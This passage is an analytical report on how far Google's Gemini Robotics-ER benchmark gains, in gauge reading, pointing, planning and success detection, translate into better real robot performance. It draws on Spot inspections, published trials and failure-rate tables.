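The range of error a test allows can change a score a great deal. On the 10-bar dial, with a limit of ±0.1 bar, the reading with the misplaced needle tip would pass but the one with the misplaced centre would fail. With a limit of ±0.5 bar, both would pass, as would the reading made without zooming. ER 1.5 scored 23% on Google's test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same generation, scored 30.2% overall on the real images in MeasureBench. This suggests that Google's test was not especially lenient, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different images.

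A score that counts readings as right or wrong also doesn't show how large the errors are. If a plant needs an alarm at 8 bar, reading 6.4 as 6.8 would do no harm, but reading 9.4 as 6.4 would miss a dangerous pressure. Each error could count as one failure in Google's 7%.

Moving needles are also a problem. To pass Fu and colleagues' tests, a model needed an average error of no more than 5% and a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true readings. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash failed on every combination of gauge and motion. Over ten runs of one test, Flash's average error was about 14%. In one example with a circular gauge, all four models read the starting value correctly, but then Pro's reading stayed the same and Flash's rose too slowly.

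In Google's sample prompt for ER 2, the model receives one photograph of a gauge and has to estimate how long the value will take to reach the maximum "at the current rate". A single photograph doesn't show a rate, so a developer would need at least two readings and the time between them.

Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 on ten types of instrument, adding digital displays, linear scales, rulers and liquid thermometers to the earlier dials and sight glasses. They report that ER 2 had the highest accuracy of the models they compared. Digital displays were far easier than dials in MeasureBench, so including them could raise a model's score even if it reads needles no better than before.

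### Spot's inspection rounds

Google added instrument reading because of its work with Boston Dynamics, the maker of the four-legged robot Spot. Spot walks through industrial plants and photographs thermometers, pressure gauges and sight glasses that people would otherwise have to check on foot. In a webinar, Boston Dynamics said that many sight glasses have no digital connection, so maintenance teams have to look at them regularly to see whether the oil needs topping up.

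Spot's newer camera has 25× optical zoom, which can make a gauge fill the picture before the model receives it. Optical zoom captures more detail, whereas cropping a photograph only enlarges the detail already there.

The pictures go to Orbit, Boston Dynamics' software for managing robots and reviewing their data. Orbit's AIVI-Learning service answers questions about the pictures, such as whether a door is open or how full a sight glass is. Boston Dynamics moved all the service's customers to a version based on Gemini and ER 1.6 by 8 April 2026, six days before Google's public announcement. The update added support for gauges, which Spot customers could already read automatically by buying a computer-vision add-on from another company, Levatas.

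Boston Dynamics promises higher accuracy, especially for digital displays, but gives no figures. Customers can see the reasoning behind each answer, which may help them find out why a reading was wrong. They must share their data so that the company can train and improve its models. Updates happen in the cloud without any work by the customer, but a plant that has checked the service against its own gauges would need to repeat the check after a model change.

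In Google's April post, Marco da Silva, who runs the Spot business, said that instrument reading and more reliable reasoning would let the robot react to problems "completely autonomously". But the December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* warns that the output of its AI inspections may be inaccurate and that customers should verify it independently before making decisions. If a worker has to walk to every gauge to do that, the robot saves little time. It might be more practical to have someone check the photographs behind unusual readings, plus a random sample of the normal ones to catch missed problems.

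The partnership also covers work beyond inspection. According to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics and Google Deepmind are using Gemini to make Spot smarter* (2026), the companies announced in January that Google DeepMind's models would support the humanoid robot Atlas. In an earlier experiment that grew out of a 2025 hackathon, Boston Dynamics engineers used ER 1.5 to have Spot tidy shoes and drinks cans in a house. The model could choose only from a fixed set of actions, such as moving to a location, taking a picture or grasping an object. The engineers called the tidying work experimental, but described the inspection service as a practical improvement already in use.

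### Results from working plants

The largest recent field result comes from a GlobalFoundries chip factory in Singapore, where two Spots have walked nearly 900 km since April and completed more than 90,000 inspections, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Atlas Enters a Chip Fab Four Years After Spot Learned the Route* (2026). They work on the floors below the cleanroom, among the pumps and gas lines. Boston Dynamics reports a 99% mission success rate and is extending Spot's use to GlobalFoundries factories worldwide, according to International Business Times' *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal* (2026).

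A robot could complete a mission successfully, photograph every gauge and still send back wrong readings. If all 90,000 inspections had been gauge readings and the model had been right 93% of the time, about 6,300 readings would have been wrong. The real number could be much lower, since Spot also makes thermal and acoustic inspections, which don't involve reading a dial.

Other results show that robot inspections can be useful, but they provide little evidence about ER 1.6. Boston Dynamics reports that Spot's data led to 72 work orders in six months at a Michelin factory in South Carolina, and that the brewer AB InBev cut average repair times from a few months to 13 days at its brewery in Leuven. A press article on Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage* page links the Michelin figure to software updates with Gemini Robotics-ER. This link is doubtful because Digital Trends' *Watch Boston Dynamics’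 Spot robot helping out at Michelin* covered the Michelin pilot about four years after Spot became available for work. That was around 2024, before Google had released any Gemini Robotics-ER model.

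## How far higher scores make a better robot

Concluding from a better test score that a robot will work better requires four premises:

1. The test images resemble what the robot will see.
2. The skill that improved is one that limits the robot.
3. The model's answers arrive in time.
4. The VLA can carry out what the model decides.

If any of these is false, a model can score twenty points higher on a test without making the robot any better. For example, a model that locates a pen perfectly won't help a robot whose gripper can't hold it.

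A direct test of how much the higher scores improve a robot would be to run the same robot with ER 1.5 and then with ER 1.6 as its orchestrator. There seems to be no published trial of this kind, including with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The nearest evidence comes from trials comparing ER 1.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ER 2 with ER 1.6.

### Whether the pictures match the workplace

Google built one test set from examples supplied by early testers, who had used the original Gemini Robotics-ER in their own fields. The models had to mark objects in the testers' pictures with boxes or points. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that ER 1.5 did better than the original model and the leading general models of the time. The testers' pictures are much closer to real work than photographs from the web. But people who found the original model useless would probably have sent Google fewer examples, so the set may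 leave out the workplaces where these models do worst.

*Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the robot maker AgiBot, gives an idea of how much resemblance matters. The researchers introduced ERIQ (Embodied Reasoning Intelligence Quotient), a set of 6,052 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about real robot trials. They also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, partly on recordings from AgiBot's robots, so that the training pictures would match what those robots see.

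Training raised the model's ERIQ score from 58.6% to 82.7% and its average on four public tests of spatial understanding from 70.3% to 80.7%. This removed 58% of the failures on ERIQ but only 35% on the public tests. On ERIQ's success-detection questions, the trained model scored 85.3%, while the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4%.

A company that uses AgiBot's robots might well prefer the small model. The result is much weaker evidence for preferring it on other robots, because when Chen's success detector was tested in laboratories that were new to it, its specialised training gave no measurable benefit.

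A robot's own mistakes also produce scenes that a test set may lack, such as a desk where the arm has knocked over the pen holder, and the model has to plan for them. A developer can check for this with fairly little effort by running the candidate models on a few hundred pictures from the robot's own cameras, including some from failed attempts.

### Where a robot's failures come from

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* provides the best evidence on which skills limit a robot, in a trial of eight long tasks across two kinds of two-armed robot, ALOHA and a pair of Franka arms. In three tasks, including one about a nut allergy, the system had to search the web to find out which objects fitted the request. Two others tested memory by having the robot restore an earlier arrangement of objects. Two involved handling soft items on shelves or hangers, and the last, putting blocks in a drawer, took nine steps.

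The team compared three systems: the VLA alone with thinking mode on, the same VLA with Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator, and the same VLA with ER 1.5 as orchestrator. They alternated the systems at the same robot station, so differences in hardware or lighting can't easily explain the results. The table shows the failure rates for the two systems with an orchestrator.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ER 1.5 | Reduction in points | Share of failures removed |
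|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 25.5% | 9% | 16.5 | 65% |
| Success detection | 6% | 4% | 2 | 33% |
| Action | 13% | 9% | 4 | 31% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% | 22.5 | 51% |

Changing the orchestrator halved the failures. Almost three-quarters of the 22.5-point improvement came from planning, for which Google's April 2026 chart has no score. The chart has two scores for success detection, which accounted for 2 points of the improvement.

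The failure rates appear to be per step, so small differences can matter a lot over a long task. Suppose a task has nine steps, each step fails independently 22% of the time, and one failure spoils the whole task. The robot would then finish 11% of the time. A new model that halved the success-detection failures would raise that to 13%, and one that halved the planning failures instead would raise it to 18%.

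This calculation probably undervalues the skills in the April chart, because Google's three categories show where a failure appeared, which is not always where it began. If an orchestrator misses one of five gifts and plans only four steps, Google would presumably record a planning failure, although the mistake was in counting. A better success detector can also prompt a retry after the VLA drops something, saving a step that would otherwise have ended as an action failure.

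The fall in action failures is a little surprising because both systems used the same VLA. If planning failures come first and the categories don't overlap, the VLA failed on 17% of correctly planned steps with Flash and 10% with ER 1.5. ER 1.5 may have phrased its instructions so that they were easier for the VLA to follow, or left the objects in less awkward positions. Some of the difference could also be chance.

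Google also gave each system a progress score, which measures how much of a task the robot completed. The VLA alone scored at most 44% on any task, while the system with ER 1.5 often scored close to 80%. On the more complex tasks, the system with ER 1.5 scored nearly twice as high as the one with Flash. If ER 1.5's score was near 80% on those tasks, Flash's was a little above 40%, so a general orchestrator may have added little to what the VLA could do alone.

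A progress score gives credit for partly finished tasks, so a robot that always put away four blocks out of five could score 80% without ever finishing a task. The VLA was also at a disadvantage in the three tasks that needed a web search, because only the orchestrator could do one.

The trial compares a robotics model with a general one from the same generation, so it corresponds more closely to the April chart's gap between ER 1.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash than to the gap between ER 1.6 and ER 1.5. Whether a planning advantage of this size survived into the next generation is unknown. If Gemini 3.0 Flash plans much better than 2.5 Flash did, robotics training has fewer planning mistakes left to remove. ER 1.5's planning had already looked weaker on outside benchmarks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher.

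Planning may matter less in a system that has no VLA. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) introduced NativeEmbodied, a set of simulated tasks in which a VLM must choose low-level actions itself. It has three kinds of complex task, and four kinds of simple task that each isolate one basic skill. The best models were clearly weak at some basic skills, which severely limited them on the complex tasks. A developer who connects an ER model straight to an arm's controls is in a similar position and would have more reason to care about a better pointing score than someone with a good VLA.

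### ER 2 with a human at the controls

For ER 2, Hansen and Xu again compared whole systems, with ER 1.6 as the older orchestrator. They tested both models with a real VLA, with a VLA in simulation and with a person controlling the robot remotely. ER 2 did better in all three settings. They show the sizes of the leads only in a chart image, so the text supports only the ranking.

The setting with a human operator helps isolate the orchestrator's errors, because a person can carry out almost any reasonable instruction. If the orchestrator asks for the blue pen and the operator picks it up, any remaining failure probably comes from the orchestrator. As an invented example, suppose a robot finishes 60% of its tasks with the VLA and 90% with a human operator. About 30 points of failure would come from movement and 10 from reasoning or timing, so even a perfect orchestrator could hardly raise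 the VLA system's success rate above 70%.

ER 2 also led in this setting, where it wasn't paired with Google's VLA, so its lead is less likely to come from Google having trained the two models to suit each other.

However, human operators can hide an orchestrator's mistakes. If an operator is told to put the pen in "the holder" when there are two, they may guess correctly where a VLA would not. Unless the operators were told to follow every instruction literally, this setting would make both models look better than they are and could shrink the gap between them.

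Simulation makes it easy to repeat the same task many times. Google ran more than 90% of its test episodes in simulation while developing its vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, and found that simulated and real trials ranked systems in much the same order. This supports using simulation to rank two models, but not to predict their exact success rates on real robots.

ER 2 improved in both judgement and speed, so none of the three settings can separate their effects. The trial is good evidence that a newer ER model can make a better robot, but weaker evidence that higher scores on still pictures were the reason.

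### Reasoning scores and manipulation success

More generally, the ERIQ study by Liu and colleagues reports a "strong positive correlation" between reasoning scores and robot performance, and calls ERIQ a reliable predictor of success. But it gives no correlation coefficient, and its evidence comes from five versions of the same 3B model.

They turned each of the five versions into a VLA and tested it in simulation on picking up objects. Three kinds of instruction identified the object directly, by its position or by its colour. The versions differed in whether they trained on questions about images, on robot movements or on both. All then trained further on 1,200 real robot episodes, and one kept training on questions during that stage. The last two columns average the results across the three kinds of instruction.

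| Main training | ERIQ score | Followed the instruction | Picked up the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 15% | 4% |
| Questions only | 82.7 | 23% | 2% |
| Movements only | 0.0 | 51% | 13% |
| Questions and movements | 80.4 | 73% | 12% |
| Questions and movements, with questions continued | 80.4 | 75% | 27% |

The version with the highest ERIQ score was the worst at picking things up, and the version that scored zero did better than three of the other four. Across the five versions, the correlation between ERIQ score and picking success is only about 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The zero is probably misleading, since a model trained only on movements may have lost the ability to answer questions in words. Without that version, the correlation is about 0.38, but four versions of one model are far too few to establish a relationship.

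The table suggests, more narrowly, that good reasoning helps a robot once it can already move competently but does little before then. With questions added to the movement training, the robot went to the right object 73% of the time instead of 51%, but it was no better at picking the object up. Success doubled only when the model kept training on questions during the final stage.

Trials on a real AgiBot G1 robot support the same conclusion. Each scene contained 4 to 11 objects, including lookalikes such as a blue sponge next to a blue toy. One VLA, π0-FAST, was good at approaching the right object but often failed to grasp it, because it encoded movements too coarsely for millimetre-scale work. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 moved well but often chose the wrong object.

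Scores from robot trials can also mislead. Whether asked for the higher or the lower of two bottles, π0.5 always took the lower one, so it earned a partial score without showing that it understood the instruction.

Even a strong correlation across models would not predict the benefit of a single upgrade. Models with high pointing scores are often also larger and better at planning, and either could be what helps the robot, so an upgrade that improves only pointing may help less. Comparisons across models also tend to cover a wide range of scores. Robots may do much better with a model that scores 80% than with one that scores 30%, but not noticeably better than with one that scores 76%.

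*VLM4VLA* (2026) turned various VLMs into VLAs and compared them on three benchmarks. Starting from a VLM was consistently better than training from scratch, but a VLM's general ability poorly predicted how well it would control a robot. Improving a VLM's specific embodied skills didn't reliably improve control. The main weakness was in the part of the model that processes images, and training that part on information relevant to control produced consistent gains.

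Results for Embodied-R1.5, the open 8B model from Yuan and colleagues, are more encouraging. They converted it into a VLA without large-scale training on robot movements, and it completed 97.3% of the tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. π0.5, also without such training, scored 93.6%. Yuan and colleagues credit Embodied-R1.5's embodied reasoning, but the two VLAs differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the higher score.

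Both *VLM4VLA* and the ERIQ study concern VLMs that become VLAs. ER 1.6 stays separate from the VLA and gives it instructions in words, so the results apply to ER 1.6 only indirectly. The results are still a reason not to assume that a skill shown on a test will carry over to a robot.

### Trials in which points move the arm

Pointing affects a robot most directly when a program moves the arm to wherever the model points. Yuan and colleagues tested Embodied-R1.5 in this way on two real robots, with no training on the specific tasks. The model planned the steps, supplied points or paths for a simpler motion program to follow, and checked the results. The table shows successes out of six attempts for Embodied-R1.5, its predecessor and RoboBrain 2.0, another open robotics model.

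| Task | Embodied-R1 | RoboBrain 2.0 | Embodied-R1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a named object on a plate | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Move a tool, gripping it by the handle | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Pick a toy duck by its place in a row | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Separate stacked cups | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Open a cabinet door | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Embodied-R1.5 averaged 72.8% on nine pointing benchmarks, against 58.7% and 52.6% for the other two models. It also had the best robot results, but the benefit of better pointing depended heavily on the task. Putting an object on a plate was easy for all three models, so the lead in pointing made almost no visible difference. It mattered much more for tools, where the arm has to grip a particular part. On a benchmark about pointing to parts of objects, Embodied-R1.5 scored 82.9% and the others 56.6% and 45.6%.

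The result with the cups is harder to interpret because separating them also takes planning, and Embodied-R1.5 was well ahead on planning benchmarks too. The door was difficult because, although a point can mark the handle, the arm also has to follow the door's arc as it opens.

Six attempts per task is very few. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time would still succeed on all six about one time in twenty. The increase from two successes to six with the tools is probably real, but the differences of one success could easily be chance.

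In a larger test in simulation, Yuan and colleagues used Embodied-R1.5's points with one fixed set of motion rules on seven tasks. This approach averaged 65.0%, compared with 72.9% for π0.5 after it had trained on 400 demonstrations of each task.

The averages don't show the large differences on individual tasks, which go in both directions. With points, the robot pressed a bell 99% of the time, compared with 66% for π0.5, but it placed a shoe correctly only 50% of the time, compared with 93% for π0.5. An arm mostly needs to know where a bell is to press it, but to place a shoe it probably also has to turn it the right way round, which a single point can't specify.

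This study tested ER 1.5 only on pictures, so there are no ER 1.5 robot results to compare with these. The trials give developers whose robots press buttons or move simple objects a good reason to take pointing scores seriously.

### Whether the answer comes in time

A correct answer can be less useful if it arrives late. In success detection, a late "yes" counts as wrong, and slow answers also make the whole task take longer. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step takes eight seconds of movement, and the orchestrator needs three seconds before each step to look and decide. The robot then stands still for 30 seconds, and the task takes 110 seconds instead of 80.

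Hansen and Xu call these interruptions "stop-and-think" pauses. ER 2 avoids them by working out the next step while the robot is still moving. Working ahead suits planning better than checking. An orchestrator can decide early that the pen goes into the holder after the robot picks it up, but it can't confirm that the gripper has the pen until the gripper closes.

The need for speed can also change which model is best. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, ER 1.5's scores rose as Google let it think for longer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose relatively little. If Google gave every model a long time to think in the April tests, and ER 1.6 benefits from extra time as ER 1.5 did, its lead over Gemini 3.0 Flash would be smaller on a robot that needs quick answers.

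The connection also adds delay. Developers reach ER 2 through Google's online service, so every picture has to travel to a data centre and the answer has to come back. Parada explains that Google offers a model for robots that must work without a network, but it is a VLA. A robot that lost its connection could go on moving, but it would have no orchestrator unless the developer supplied another.

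Some jobs don't need a fast answer. When Spot photographs a gauge on an inspection round, an answer a minute later is usually as good as an immediate one, so a test score without a time limit is a fair guide to performance.

### What the arm can do with a good instruction

If an orchestrator gives a perfect instruction for something the VLA can't do, the robot still fails. Gemini Robotics 2, the VLA released with ER 2 in July 2026, could tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand. But Parada acknowledged that the robots still had to become faster, and that Google was working towards human-level dexterity. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, judged from Google's figures that the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks.

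Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and speeds 20% to 30% higher. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives results for individual tasks.

| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
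| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

These very large improvements came from the model that moves the robot. No orchestrator could have got the baseline to close the toolbox by repeating the instruction. The product page that accompanies Parada's announcement credits 2.5 with "human-level dexterity". That claim fits the result with the tongs better than the 40% success rate at folding trousers, which would not seem dexterous in a person.

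The figures also help to show when a better success detector is worth having. Suppose the VLA succeeds with probability p, a perfect detector notices every failure, and the robot can start again from the same position. One retry then adds this much to the chance of success:

p × (1 − p)

At 0% a retry adds nothing, because the second attempt will fail too. At 100% there is nothing to retry. The benefit is greatest in the middle. For trousers at 40%, one retry adds 24 points and brings success to 64%. For the toolbox lid at 93%, it adds less than 7. Improvements in VLAs can therefore make a good ER model more valuable at first, as tasks go from impossible to unreliable, and less valuable later, as they become routine. (In a long task, even a rare failure can still be worth catching.)

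In a factory trial reported in 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an ER model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands of Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, the robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time.

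Google did not disclose how many attempts were made, how long the task took or how fast the line moved. It is also unclear whether the 96% is for single parts or whole containers. If it is for single parts and a container holds ten, about 66% of containers would be free of mistakes. The trial had no second orchestrator for comparison, so it can't show how much the ER model contributed.

According to 智东西, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance when it moved to the real production line. A company that can afford such training doesn't need Google's test images to resemble its factory.

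Models that understand images can also help a robot before it starts work. While developing 2.5, Google used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to suggest what had gone wrong in videos of failed attempts, then tested possible fixes in simulation and on real robots. Argon also generated thousands of simulated practice runs from pictures of real scenes. A model used this way can take as long as it needs on each video. Its answers can also improve the VLA itself, which an orchestrator's instructions can't do.
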